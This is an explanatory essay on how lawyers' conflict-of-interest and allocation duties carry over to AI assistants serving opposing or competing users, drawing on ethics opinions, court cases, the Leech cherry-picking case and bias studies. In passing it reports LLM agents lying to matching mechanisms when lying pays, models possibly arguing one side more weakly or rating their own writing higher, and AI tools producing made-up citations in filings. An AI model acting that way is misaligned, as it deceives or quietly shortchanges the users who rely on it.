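The ABA's ethics committee considered the problem in Formal Opinion 93-377 (1993). Between the opinion and the comment, Dana would have to ask:

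- whether the cases are in the same court, or at least the same jurisdiction
- whether they are going on at the same time
- whether the issue is important enough to decide either case
- how much a ruling in one case would affect the other
- whether she or her firm would be inclined to "soft pedal" an argument to protect the other client.

Lawyers summarize the opinion differently. Stinson reads it as finding a conflict whenever a firm argues both sides in the same jurisdiction at the same time. Entertainment Law & Finance (2003) also requires a substantial risk that a precedent for one client, even a nonbinding one, will materially undercut the other. McGuireWoods' *ABA-377* treats a shared jurisdiction as a factor that increases this risk. Under the last two readings, Dana might be able to continue if the cases were in trial courts at opposite ends of the state. Otherwise she must refuse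 the second case, withdraw from the first if she can, or get both clients' informed consent. Giving Cara to Eli wouldn't help, because the result is the same for two lawyers in one firm.

The State Bar of California was much more permissive under the rules it had at the time. It said a lawyer may argue both sides of a question before the same judge even if this will probably hurt one of the clients, though a prudent lawyer would tell both clients.

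Positional conflicts are also easy to miss. Stinson's column answers a lawyer who was about to argue in federal court that federal law overrode a state law. The lawyer had learned by accident that a partner was about to argue the opposite in state court. Their firm's conflict checks didn't track legal arguments. *Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter that covers Colorado water lawyers, warns that these lawyers are especially exposed to positional conflicts because a few specialized courts hear many similar issues. The conflict may also appear only after the lawyer has taken the case.

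### Two death penalty appeals

In *Williams v. State*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in January 2002, the lawyer Bernard O'Donnell asked to leave the case because he noticed he had a conflict of interest. A jury had voted 10 to 2 to recommend the death penalty for his client Joseph Williams, and the trial judge believed he had to give that vote "great weight." O'Donnell could argue on appeal that this was a mistake. But he also represented another client, Garden, whose jury had voted 10 to 2 against the death penalty. In Garden's appeal, pending in the same court, O'Donnell had already argued that the trial judge should have given the jury's vote great weight.

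If the court agreed with O'Donnell about Garden, it would undermine the argument he wanted to make for Williams, and vice versa. He told the court he worried about creating a bad precedent for one of his clients, losing credibility with the judges, and making his clients doubt his loyalty. The prosecution agreed that he should withdraw.

Delaware's comment at the time said that a lawyer could ordinarily argue opposite positions in different trial courts, but that doing so in an appellate court at the same time might not be acceptable. The apparent reasoning was that a trial judge's ruling affects only one case, while an appellate ruling makes law for everyone. The court noted that the ABA's committee had rejected this distinction, but O'Donnell had a conflict with or without it. The test was whether he could effectively argue both sides without compromising either client, and the court concluded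 that he couldn't. It let him withdraw so that it could appoint someone else, though it didn't find that he had actually held anything back. A D.C. Bar opinion suggests that sending the appeals to separate panels generally wouldn't help, because panels of the same court talk to each other and defer to each other's decisions.

### When one assistant drafts both briefs

Suppose Ben and Cara, in separate sessions, each ask the same AI assistant to draft a brief on opposite sides of the same legal question. When an adviser argues both sides, a precedent won for one client can hurt the other, the adviser may argue less forcefully, and the court may trust the adviser less.

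If Ben wins his appeal first, Cara will probably lose because of the precedent, no matter who wrote his brief. Refusing to help Ben would protect her only if he couldn't get an equally good brief elsewhere. Under the rule, Cara can count on her own lawyer not to make the law worse for her. She can reasonably expect this of Dana, but the assurance means less coming from a session that contains no mention of Cara. An operator that built a special drafting tool for employers would be more like Dana, because it would be investing in the precedents that hurt Cara.

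The risk of holding back changes more when the adviser is an AI. Dana might weaken Ben's argument to protect Cara, but the assistant normally has no information about Cara. Its training may still have left it better at arguing one side. If it was trained on many more articles attacking noncompete agreements than defending them, it might write Ben a weaker brief. He would have trouble noticing because he can't see Cara's brief.

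The assistant doesn't have a reputation with the judge the way O'Donnell did. Law students in moot court competitions argue one side and then the other within hours and lose no credibility, because everyone knows it's an exercise. A judge could see an AI draft the same way, except that a lawyer signs the brief and vouches for it. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma wrote that software can produce words but can't give them belief.

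Judges may therefore distrust AI advocacy in general, whether or not the same assistant works for both sides. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, objected in an order that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their biases but the people who program AI systems don't. He concluded that the systems "hold no allegiance to any client" (Fortune, 2023). In November 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, banned AI from oral argument in her courtroom after a lawyer read answers to nearly all her questions from his phone. According to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, she saw no sign that he considered whether the answers were accurate or served his client, so her complaint was partly about loyalty. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* (2026) adds that she found no made-up citations in his written filings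 and didn't sanction him.

### Whether models argue both sides equally well

It's hard to test whether a model favors one client over another because one side may have the better case. If Cara's brief is more convincing than Ben's, the law may be on her side.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries, so a fair analysis should be the same for each. It scores the differences, with lower scores meaning more even treatment, and compares them with scores on a control set. The gap between the main and control scores was largest for two Qwen3.5 models, at 2.11 and 1.73 points. Refusals explain much of this gap, since both models' scores fell substantially when pairs with a refusal or a rejected premise were excluded. GPT-OSS-120B also refused often, but it usually refused both versions of a scenario, and only 3.8% of its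 pairs had a one-sided refusal.

If the AI helped the other side but refused to help Ben, he would see the refusal and could go elsewhere. A brief that left out his best argument would be a harder problem for him because it would look finished.

Telling a model which side to take may not fully correct a bias. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that prompting changed some of the models' political stances but not others. Grok-3-mini's stances were the hardest to change and Mistral-7B's the easiest, and no prompting technique changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. But the study measured which side models took, and a good advocate can argue well for a position she rejects.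 The language effect is arguably more worrying, because if it carried over to legal work, a worker who wrote in Spanish and an employer who wrote in English might get different help for reasons unrelated to the law.

Developers can also try to train models to be more even-handed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, which compares a model's answers to requests for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. It uses 3,240 new pairs of prompts, covering 60 broad categories and nine types of task. One model trains on examples labeled with each text's editorial perspective, another on the same examples without labels, and a third with the labels shuffled. The first model is meant to become more even-handed when a later prompt carries the label "UNBIASED."

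Ben and Cara each want a brief biased in their own favor, and to the same degree, rather than the neutrality that might be useful in a news summary. A model could give them both timid drafts full of concessions and still look even-handed, so a test of advocacy has to measure strength as well as balance.

None of these tests used legal briefs, but a provider could adapt the swapping method. It would invent two equally plausible legal rules, one favoring the employer and one favoring the worker, and have the assistant write a brief for each side. Then it would swap the rules, so that each side relied on the argument the other had used before. Suppose lawyers who didn't know the purpose of the test gave the employer's brief 70 points and the worker's 78 in the first version, then 72 and 80 after the swap. The worker's brief would have kept its eight-point lead, so the model's tilt toward the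 worker would be a better explanation than the strength of the arguments.

### When both sides, or the judge, use AI

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen in Mississippi over legal fees, and lawyers on both sides used AI without checking its output. NDTV's *US Judge Kicks Off Lawyers From Both Sides For Using AI* quotes another lawyer, Rob Freund, as saying the two clients "basically were paying for ChatGPT (or whatever LLM) to argue against itself."

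The *Sanctions Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi concerns opposing lawyers who both used AI tools. Withers's lawyer used a drafting program called First Drafts. The city's lawyer used unnamed research software from a designer in Houston, and first told the court that it was built for the places where her firm usually practiced, which didn't include Mississippi. The order doesn't identify the models behind these products, so they could have been the same, but there's no evidence that they were. Withers's brief cited two nonexistent cases and the city's two filings cited four, with none in common.

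More worryingly, the judge, Sharion Aycock, had to raise the matter herself after she couldn't find the cases. Opposing lawyers are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but the order doesn't mention either side doing so. She cancelled the trial, fined the two lawyers who had drafted the filings $2,500 and $3,500, and barred them from appearing in the district's federal court for two years. She also disqualified and fined the two local lawyers who had let their signatures go on filings they hadn't checked, which left both clients without any lawyers.

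Judges have had the same problem. In October 2026 a federal appeals court removed Judge Henry Wingate from a case about Mississippi's restrictions on diversity programs. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors in a restraining order Wingate had issued in July 2025. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that weren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who didn't appear in the record. The corrected version still cited a nonexistent case. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which reached the docket by mistake.

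Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out in a letter to Wingate that a lawyer in another of the judge's cases was in trouble for using AI to draft a brief that cited nonexistent authorities. In Oklahoma, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a state judge admitted using ChatGPT to research an order that cited two nonexistent cases. None of these accounts shows a lawyer and a judge using the same model in the same case.

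A court could still easily end up using the same model as one of the parties, and this would matter even if every citation were real. Suppose Ben's lawyer drafts with one model and the judge's clerk asks the same model which brief is stronger. Language models tend to rate their own writing above other models' writing, so Ben might get an unfair advantage over an opponent who used a different one. If both sides used the clerk's model, the advantage would disappear, but the model might overlook the same arguments when checking the briefs as it did when drafting them. The judge could avoid these problems by using a different model from the parties, but she would have to ask which ones they used. If she announced her own choice, lawyers would have a reason to switch to it.

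### A library for both sides, or one voice

The case for letting one assistant argue both sides resembles the case for letting a debate coach prepare both teams for a practice round, as long as she works equally hard for each. A public library likewise has no conflict of interest when it lends the same book to both sides of a lawsuit. The case is strongest for people who can't afford a lawyer. Cara's former employer can presumably pay for a good brief, while she may have no other source of help. The lawyer in Rosenstengel's courtroom defended his use of AI partly on these grounds, telling Reuters that it could help employees challenge companies with far more resources.

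O'Donnell could withdraw because the court could appoint another lawyer. A provider that followed his example would have to turn away whichever of Ben and Cara asked second, and then everyone else on that person's side of the question.

The comparison with a library is weaker in one respect, because a library has books by people who disagree, while an assistant may give everyone much the same draft. Suppose only one lawyer in 20 would think of a particular good argument against noncompete agreements. If ten workers with ten independent lawyers bring cases, the chance that at least one lawyer raises it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten lawyers rely on one system that has the same one-in-20 chance of knowing the argument, and always uses it if it does, the chance is only 5%. A court needs to hear a good argument only once, so it is much worse off when every lawyer misses the same one.

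This is an extreme case, because replies from one model vary between sessions and lawyers add their own ideas. A model may also know many more arguments than a typical lawyer. If the shared system had a 50% chance of knowing this particular argument, the courts would be better off with it than with ten independent lawyers. The calculation is not evidence that AI has already made briefs more alike.

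Legislatures have a different problem, because they often consider how many people hold an opinion as well as the arguments for it. If 5,000 people ask the same assistant to write to their state senator about noncompete agreements, the letters may make the same three points in the same order. The senator might mistakenly conclude that 5,000 people had reached the same view independently, or mistakenly dismiss the letters as an organized campaign.

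Competition between providers would help if their models differed enough. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes most leading models as politically similar, with a left-of-center tendency, and combined different models as judges to reduce the effect. But Alali and colleagues found models taking opposing stances on several issues, so the similarity is far from complete. Lawyers can also protect variety by writing down their own arguments before opening the app. If all ten did this, the courts would keep the 40% chance of hearing the unusual argument and gain whatever the model added.

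## Clients who compete for the same scarce opportunity

Identical advice from one assistant does more harm when clients want something that only one of them can have than when they can all act on it. Ten lawyers who get the same argument, for example, can all still file a brief.

Suppose 100 people ask the same assistant which of ten flats to apply for. All the viewings are at noon on Saturday, so each person can go to only one, and each landlord picks a tenant at random from whoever turns up. The flat on Oak Street is the best of the ten. An assistant that considers each person separately sends all 100 to Oak Street, so only one person gets a flat and the other nine flats stay empty. If the assistant spreads people across all the viewings, ten people get flats.

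Oak Street would be a good choice for any one of these people if the other 99 had spread out across other flats. The advice fails because it doesn't account for what the assistant is telling everyone else. A human adviser with three clients can safely ignore the effect of giving them all the same advice, but an assistant used by most of a city's renters can't. Trying again doesn't help much, because if the assistant sends the 99 who missed out to the second-best flat the next week, only one flat fills each week.

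### Who goes to the worse flat

Some clients have to go to the other nine viewings. Whether the assistant is serving them loyally depends on how many clients it sends to each viewing. Suppose getting the Oak Street flat would be worth $1,900 to any of the 100 clients, and getting any of the other flats would be worth $900.

| Advice | People sent to Oak Street | People sent to each other flat | Average gain if sent to Oak Street | Average gain if sent elsewhere |
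|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to the best flat | 100 | 0 | $19 | No one sent |
| Equal numbers | 10 | 10 | $190 | $90 |
| More people to the best flat | 19 | 9 | $100 | $100 |

With equal numbers, a renter sent to Elm Street has a one-in-ten chance of a $900 gain, or $90 on average, which is much better than $19. But if she went to Oak Street as the eleventh applicant, she would average about $173. An adviser who worked only for her, and knew where the others were going, would send her there. The assistant instead gives her a lower expected gain to benefit the people it sent to Oak Street.

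With 19 people at Oak Street and nine everywhere else, she averages $100 at Elm Street and would average only $95 if she switched to Oak Street. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. An adviser working only for her would also send her to Elm Street. So an adviser can send a client to the worse flat without being disloyal, provided that enough people are competing for the better flat to make trying for it worth less to her on average.

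The assistant also has to be honest about why it recommends Elm Street. It can tell her that the Oak Street flat is nicer but she has a better chance of getting the one on Elm Street. Telling her that the Elm Street flat is nicer would be a lie, even if it got her to the right viewing.

The figures apply only if all renters value the flats in the same way, which they won't. If one renter uses a wheelchair and only Oak Street has an elevator, sending her to Elm Street is bad advice no matter how many people are at Oak Street.

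### What investment advisers, trustees and lawyers must do

Investment advisers often face this problem because a good trade may be too small for all the clients who would want it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019), the federal agency that regulates them, interprets their duties as requiring them to either eliminate the conflict or disclose it, including how they will divide opportunities, so that clients can give informed consent. An adviser may consider each client's objectives and the scope of the relationship, and doesn't have to allocate pro rata (in proportion to what each client asked for) or use any other particular method. Stradley Ronon's *Risk and Reward* (2019) quotes another passage from the interpretation that lets a client agree not to receive certain kinds of opportunity.

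The final wording is more permissive than the draft. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Interpretation of Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers*, the proposal would have required advisers to treat all clients fairly when allocating opportunities. The final version relies on disclosure instead, provided that an adviser's allocation practices do not prevent it from giving advice in its clients' best interest. Splitting the renters equally arguably fails that condition even if the assistant discloses it, because the renter at Elm Street would do better by ignoring the advice.

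The disclosure also has to be specific. The SEC considers disclosure inadequate if an adviser mentions that it has "other clients" without describing how it will manage conflicts between them. By that standard, an app would have to disclose its rule for choosing between users who want the same flat.

Trustees, who manage property for beneficiaries, have a duty of impartiality. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and then passes to her children. She benefits from bonds that pay high interest, while her children benefit from shares that grow in value. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted, requires the trustee to give due regard to the interests of both. The trustee doesn't have to treat them equally, and the person who set up the trust can say whom to favor. An AI provider advising 100 renters has no such instructions.

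Lawyers face the closest version of this problem when several clients settle their claims together. Suppose Dana represents ten bakers suing an oven maker, which offers a total of $1 million to settle with all of them. More for one baker means less for the others. Under the ABA's Rule 1.8(g), Dana can't take part in the deal unless each baker gives signed, written informed consent after she tells them about all the claims and each person's share. If the same rule applied to the flats, all 100 renters would have to sign, and each would learn about the other 99.

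### Ken Leech and the trades without names

The standard breach of an investment adviser's allocation duty is cherry-picking, giving favorable trades to some clients and unfavorable ones to others. The SEC's *Stephen Kenneth Leech* (2024) announced charges that Leech, a former co-chief investment officer of Western Asset Management, did this for years.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bond trader at Pasadena firm shunted $600 million to favored portfolios* (2024), Leech typically started trading around 5 a.m. and often placed dozens of trades in general accounts. He didn't assign them to clients until hours later, when he could see which were winning. The government alleged that the winners went disproportionately to Macro Opportunities, a strategy that he marketed as the firm's best ideas and that had lost 80% of its assets. The losers allegedly went to two other strategies, Core and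 Core Plus.

The delay matters because it lets a manager see which trades made money before he assigns them. Suppose he makes two trades every morning, and by the afternoon one is up $10,000 and the other is down $10,000. If he assigns them at 5 a.m., each of two portfolios gets the winner about half the time. If he waits, he can give the favored portfolio the winner every day. After 40 days it is up $400,000 and the other is down $400,000. The chance of that happening by luck is one in 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The SEC did a similar calculation with Leech's real trades and put the probability that chance explained the differences at less than one in a trillion.

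Leech's lawyer replied that the strategies were fundamentally different and that first-day performance was irrelevant to managing them. Different strategies might explain why some trades suited one better than another, but not, in any obvious way, why the trades that suited Macro Opportunities were repeatedly the ones that had already gone up.

The case has nearly ended without a trial on the fraud charges. In June 2026, Leech pleaded guilty to one count of obstructing an SEC proceeding, and prosecutors agreed to drop four fraud charges (Stempel, 2026, *Former star US bond manager Kenneth Leech pleads guilty*). The obstruction concerned his sworn testimony, in which prosecutors accused him of lying when he claimed to have had an allocation in mind as he placed his orders (Stempel, *Kenneth Leech, ancien gestionnaire vedette de fonds obligataires américains, plaide coupable*, a fuller version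 of the report).

On October 6 the SEC (2026) asked a court to approve a settlement in which Leech would pay $3 million without admitting the agency's allegations. Kelly (2026) reports in *Former Western Asset Management star bond manager fined $3 million* that he is awaiting sentence and could face six to 12 months in prison. Prosecutors still describe what he did as a fraudulent scheme, but he hasn't admitted to cherry-picking and no jury has considered that allegation.

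Western Asset agreed in June to pay $100 million, also without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC alleged that the firm knew Leech's practices differed from his colleagues' and didn't supervise him properly, according to Stempel in *Wamco, filiale de Franklin Resources, va payer une amende*. A provider whose assistant favored some renters could be in a similar position, since it controls the system and can see its results.

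A client in Core Plus would have had little chance of discovering the pattern, because it appears only when someone compares several clients' accounts. Similarly, a renter whom the assistant always sends to the worst flat viewings will think she is unlucky. An auditor with records of everyone's advice could run a test like the SEC's, and the provider could make this easier by fixing its allocation rule in advance and logging how it applied the rule each time.

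### Rules an AI adviser could follow

Unlike an investment adviser, which holds the trades it divides among clients, an AI assistant only tells people where to apply. But it still has to decide, at least implicitly, how to treat users who want the same flat.

| Rule | What the assistant must know about other users | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Nothing | Everyone goes to the same flat |
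| Randomize | Roughly how many are looking | A renter with a special reason to want one flat may get sent to another |
| First come, first served | Who asked first | Rewards people who can search all day |
| Pro rata | How much each one wants | Doesn't work for things that can't be divided, and rewards inflated requests |
| Need | Their private circumstances | Rewards exaggeration, and makes the adviser a judge of its own clients |
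| Matching mechanism | Their rankings, and usually the landlords' too | Enough people on both sides have to take part |

Randomizing works well for the 100 renters. Each session could recommend Oak Street 19% of the time and each of the other flats 9% of the time, without contacting the other sessions. The chance that a particular flat gets no applicants is less than one in 10,000. A renter who keeps asking until the answer is Oak Street gains nothing on average, because the larger number of applicants there cancels out the advantage.

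The method is much worse when there is less competition. If ten people look for ten equally good flats and each session picks one at random, only about 6.5 of the flats get an applicant on average. The sessions would need to coordinate to fill all ten.

Pro rata division suits shares better than flats, because a flat can't be divided among clients. The nearest equivalent for flats is to give every client an equal chance. With shares, if clients have ordered 10,000 and only 1,000 are available, a client who ordered 100 gets 10. But a client who expects this will order 200 to get 20.

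Giving priority to the people in greatest need is awkward for an adviser who is supposed to be on each client's side, although it sounds kinder than a lottery and a city housing office might well do it. Suppose Farah is about to lose her home and Gil wants a shorter commute. A loyal adviser would help Gil make his situation sound as urgent as possible, but would then have to decide whether to believe him when comparing his need with Farah's.

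A provider might also be tempted to send its paying subscribers to the best flats. The SEC says in a footnote that an adviser can put its own interests ahead of a client's by favoring client accounts that pay higher fees. Giving subscribers priority would raise the same objection as giving them a better model, and the clients who lost out would be even easier to identify.

### How deferred acceptance works

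A matching mechanism replaces the adviser's choice between clients with a published procedure. The best-known one is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962. Suppose Farah, Gil and Hana are looking at flats on Oak, Elm and Pine Streets, and they and the landlords have these preferences:

| Who is choosing | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
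| Farah | Oak | Elm | Pine |
| Gil | Oak | Pine | Elm |
| Hana | Elm | Oak | Pine |
| Oak's landlord | Hana | Gil | Farah |
| Elm's landlord | Farah | Hana | Gil |

Pine's landlord will take anyone. The procedure then runs like this:

1. Everyone applies to their first choice. Oak's landlord provisionally accepts Gil and rejects Farah, and Elm's landlord provisionally accepts Hana.
2. Farah applies to Elm. The landlord prefers her to Hana and drops Hana.
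3. Hana applies to Oak. The landlord prefers her to Gil and drops Gil.
4. Gil applies to Pine and gets it. Nobody has anywhere left to apply, so all the acceptances become final.

The result is stable, meaning no renter and landlord would both rather have each other than what they got. The renters can't do better by lying about their rankings, though the landlords sometimes can.

Farah and Hana would both prefer to swap flats, but the procedure doesn't allow it because Oak's landlord, who likes Gil better than Farah, could then go back to Gil. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance allows the swap by disregarding Gil's application to Oak, which led the landlord to reject Farah but didn't get Gil the flat. However, this variant sometimes lets a renter gain by lying.

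### Whether AI agents tell a mechanism the truth

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether these procedures work when AI agents apply on people's behalf. In each market, five agents sought places with five others. The two sides were job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nursery schools. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran 100 trials in each setting and compared five mechanisms with markets in which the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds.

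Deferred acceptance gave stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Free negotiation with randomly assigned conversation partners never exceeded 60%. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, the rate was mostly below 70% but nearly perfect in a few settings. Letting agents negotiate freely can evidently work, but it's hard to predict when.

The agents were also more honest than people. Hoshino and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment on human subjects that used two of the same sets of preferences:

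| Mechanism | Truthful AI agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | About 70% |

People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version, even though lying can help them there. The AI agents were less truthful under it, as the theory predicts. When a different mechanism made lying clearly advantageous, the agents lied often, and lying agents often got better places. A loyal assistant would presumably look for such loopholes, so a badly designed rule would favor the renters with the most cunning assistants.

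The simplest mechanism, which puts the applicants in random order and lets each choose their favorite of whatever is left, did very well. Between 99% and 100% of the agents were truthful, and in at least 99% of trials no applicant could have had a better place without another getting a worse one. With 100 renters and ten flats, this amounts to a lottery in which the first ten people drawn choose a flat. The mechanism ignores the landlords' preferences, so it would suit public housing better than private renting.

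The markets in the experiment were small, with five participants on each side, so nobody had to end up without a match. All the agents also knew everyone's preferences. Hoshino and colleagues chose this because it makes lying easiest and so tests the mechanisms hardest. In a real service, though, it would mean telling Gil what Farah had told her assistant.

A real service could avoid this by having each assistant send its client's ranking to a central program that keeps it private and assigns the flats by deferred acceptance. Every renter then does best by ranking the flats honestly, whatever the others do, so each assistant could be completely loyal to its own client and leave the choice between clients to the program. The provider would still have to decide whether renters or landlords apply. Of all stable matchings, deferred acceptance produces the one that is best for the side that applies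 and worst for the other, so a provider that also had landlords as customers would be favoring the renters by having them apply.

### When the first answer wins

Renters' agents might also pursue the same flats because they share a bias in how they choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Every model tested strongly preferred the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, while the share for third proposals was often close to zero.

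Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in some conditions, such as the contractor market with GPT-4.1, where first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals won 13.3%. Some agents never waited for a second offer.

Giving the agents more options also made their choices worse. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

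Neither result shows congestion among customers. Bansal and colleagues describe no limit on how many orders a business could fill, so one customer's choice didn't keep another from getting a meal. The same habit would probably do more damage with flats. If the landlord of a mediocre flat replied within a second, 100 agents might all accept and stop looking at the other nine flats, though only one could get it. To test whether a shared model causes some of this crowding, researchers could give each business a single opening, vary the share of customers' agents that run on the same model, and check whether customers lose out on more openings as that share rises.

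### When fair allocation needs confidential information

An assistant can account for competition only if it knows something about how many people want the same opportunity. Randomizing requires only a rough estimate of demand, which might come from public sources such as the number of people who have viewed a listing. A more precise estimate has to come from what users tell the assistant in confidence.

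Suppose 40 users have said they plan to apply for Oak Street and three have said Elm Street. When Gil asks for advice, the assistant could count these plans and recommend Elm Street. The 40 have no reason to object, since they have one fewer rival. But the three at Elm Street now each have a one-in-four chance instead of one in three, partly because the assistant used what they had told it. The harm is small, and they might accept it in return for similar help, but a lawyer would need to ask them first. It would be much worse if the assistant knew that Farah had offered $50 a month above the asking rent and told Gil to offer $60.

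A service could reasonably ask its users to let it count how many people want each flat, while promising not to use their offers, incomes or reasons for moving. A count of 40 people reveals very little about any one of them, but if only two people want a flat, the count can reveal one person's interest to the other.

Spreading out the advice can't help in the bakery sale, because Ben and Cara both want the bakery and there is no second one. If the assistant warned Ben that another user was preparing a bid, it would reveal what Cara had told it in confidence. It can advise each of them on what to offer without mentioning the other, and leave Ana to choose between the bids.

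## What carries over from one client to the next

A client's confidences can stay valuable long after the adviser finishes the work. Suppose Dana handled the bakery sale for Ana and sent her final bill in March. In September the oven fails, and Ben, the new owner, asks Dana to sue Ana for hiding the fault. Ana is now a former client, so Dana no longer has to advance her interests, but Dana must still refuse to represent Ben unless Ana gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

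### What lawyers owe a former client

That result comes from Rule 1.9(a), which applies when the new matter is the same as or substantially related to the earlier one and the new client's interests are materially adverse to the former client's. If Dana took an unrelated case against Ana, Rule 1.9(c) would still stop her from revealing Ana's confidences or using them against Ana, with narrow exceptions, and neither duty expires.

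Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 497 (2021), material adversity includes suing a former client, negotiating against them, or cross-examining them as a witness. A lawyer also can't attack her own earlier work, as Dana would if she wrote the sale contract for Ana and then argued for Ben that it was invalid. There has to be a specific, direct injury, and, as with current clients, general financial harm isn't enough. If Ana opened a café, Dana could help Cara open another one nearby.

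Under the official comment, two matters are substantially related if they involve the same transaction or dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that confidential facts a lawyer would normally have learned in the earlier matter would materially help the new client. In the comment's example, a lawyer who got environmental permits for a shopping center can't later represent neighbors who oppose its rezoning on environmental grounds, but she can defend a tenant whom the center is trying to evict for unpaid rent.

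### Why courts presume that confidences passed

The test comes from *T.C. Theatre v. Warner Bros.* (1953). A lawyer had represented Universal Pictures in the government's antitrust case against the film studios, then represented a cinema company that was suing Universal and others over similar conduct. Universal asked the court to remove him. Judge Edward Weinfeld held that Universal had to show only that the two matters were substantially related. The court would then assume that Universal had told the lawyer relevant secrets, and would "not inquire into their nature and extent."

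Weinfeld reasoned that a client required to prove which secrets it had shared would have to reveal them. Judge Richard Posner added in *Analytica v. NPD Research* (1983) that the only witnesses to what a lawyer had learned would be the lawyers themselves, who want to keep the new client and have a strong incentive to deny a breach of ethics.

The presumption combines two guesses, that the lawyer learned something useful and that she might use it. A court can't examine Dana's memory to test the first guess, and Dana might not notice that Ana's $400,000 minimum was influencing her advice. An AI service keeps much of its information in files and logs that someone could inspect, so the first guess may be unnecessary. The second is harder to give up, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's advice which part of its input influenced that advice.

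### How a client bargains, and what everyone knows

Suppose Dana noticed that Ana always calls her first offer final and then gives way on the third phone call. Lawyers call this kind of information "playbook knowledge". It could be more useful to Cara than any document if she later hired Dana to negotiate the purchase of Ana's café.

Under the comment to Rule 1.9, general knowledge of a former organizational client's policies and practices (playbook knowledge) ordinarily doesn't bar a lawyer from acting against that client, but knowledge of specific facts relevant to the new matter ordinarily does. In *Watkins v. Trans Union* (2017), a federal appeals court let a lawyer represent a consumer suing a credit bureau, even though he had spent years defending the bureau against consumers' lawsuits about a decade earlier. A stricter rule would make it hard to hire an experienced lawyer against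 a company that has employed most of them.

Ana isn't an organization, and the comment is stricter about individuals. In another of its examples, a lawyer who has learned extensive private financial information about a businessperson can't then represent that person's spouse in their divorce. Practices are also hard to separate from facts. "This insurer usually settles before trial" describes a practice, but "this insurer will pay up to $20,000 to settle a burned-hand claim" comes close to revealing the insurer's private limit in the next burned-hand case.

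A lawyer may use information against a former client once it has become "generally known." The ABA's Formal Opinion 479 (2017) interprets this term narrowly. Either the public in the relevant area or people in the former client's industry must widely recognize the information. A document in a public court file doesn't qualify merely because anyone could read it. If the local paper reported that the bakery sold for $415,000, Dana could probably use that price, but not the fact that Ana would have taken $400,000.

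This is a poor rule for software that can search every public court file in seconds. An assistant that found Ana's old lawsuit by starting from Cara's question would be doing ordinary research, but it would be closer to breaking the rule if something Ana had said led it there.

### Where an AI service keeps what it was told

| Channel | What it keeps | For how long | Who can reach it | Can an auditor inspect it? |
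|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended session | The transcript | Until deletion, and usually some weeks after | Ana, and people at the operator or provider with access | Yes |
| Persistent memory | Notes about Ana, or her past chats | Until she deletes them, and sometimes longer | Later sessions on her account | Mostly, though Ana may see only part of it |
| Pooled retrieval store | Many users' notes or documents together | As long as the operator chooses | Anyone whose question matches, unless software checks who owns each entry | Yes, if the service logs what each search returned |
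| Training | No separate record, only changes to the weights | As long as anyone runs the model | Potentially all its users | Not reliably |

### The ended session

Ana's session doesn't change the model's weights, so unlike Dana, who can't forget, the model has no information from that session if Ben starts one the next day. But the provider still has the transcript. Under the consumer terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI generally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but could keep for up to three years any that human reviewers had seen.

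A court can override such promises. In May 2025 the judge handling *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the company had to keep saving new ones until September. Software bugs can also expose one user's information to another. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

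Weinfeld's presumption is poorly suited to this channel because a log of the text that went into Ben's session would show whether it contained anything of Ana's. An outside examiner could check the log without showing Ben Ana's transcript. Posner's objection about self-interested witnesses still partly applies, because the provider writes and stores the log.

It's also unclear when Ana becomes a former client. She may still pay the provider $20 a month and ask it about recipes. A law firm in that position would still be acting for her, so it would have to follow the stricter rule for current clients.

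### Persistent memory

Most memory stays within one person's account. To audit five commercial assistants for *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Jarin, Le and Markopoulou invented two users with 83 personal attributes and discussed those attributes with each assistant. They gave the users unusual details so that the assistants would be unlikely to guess them later from general knowledge.

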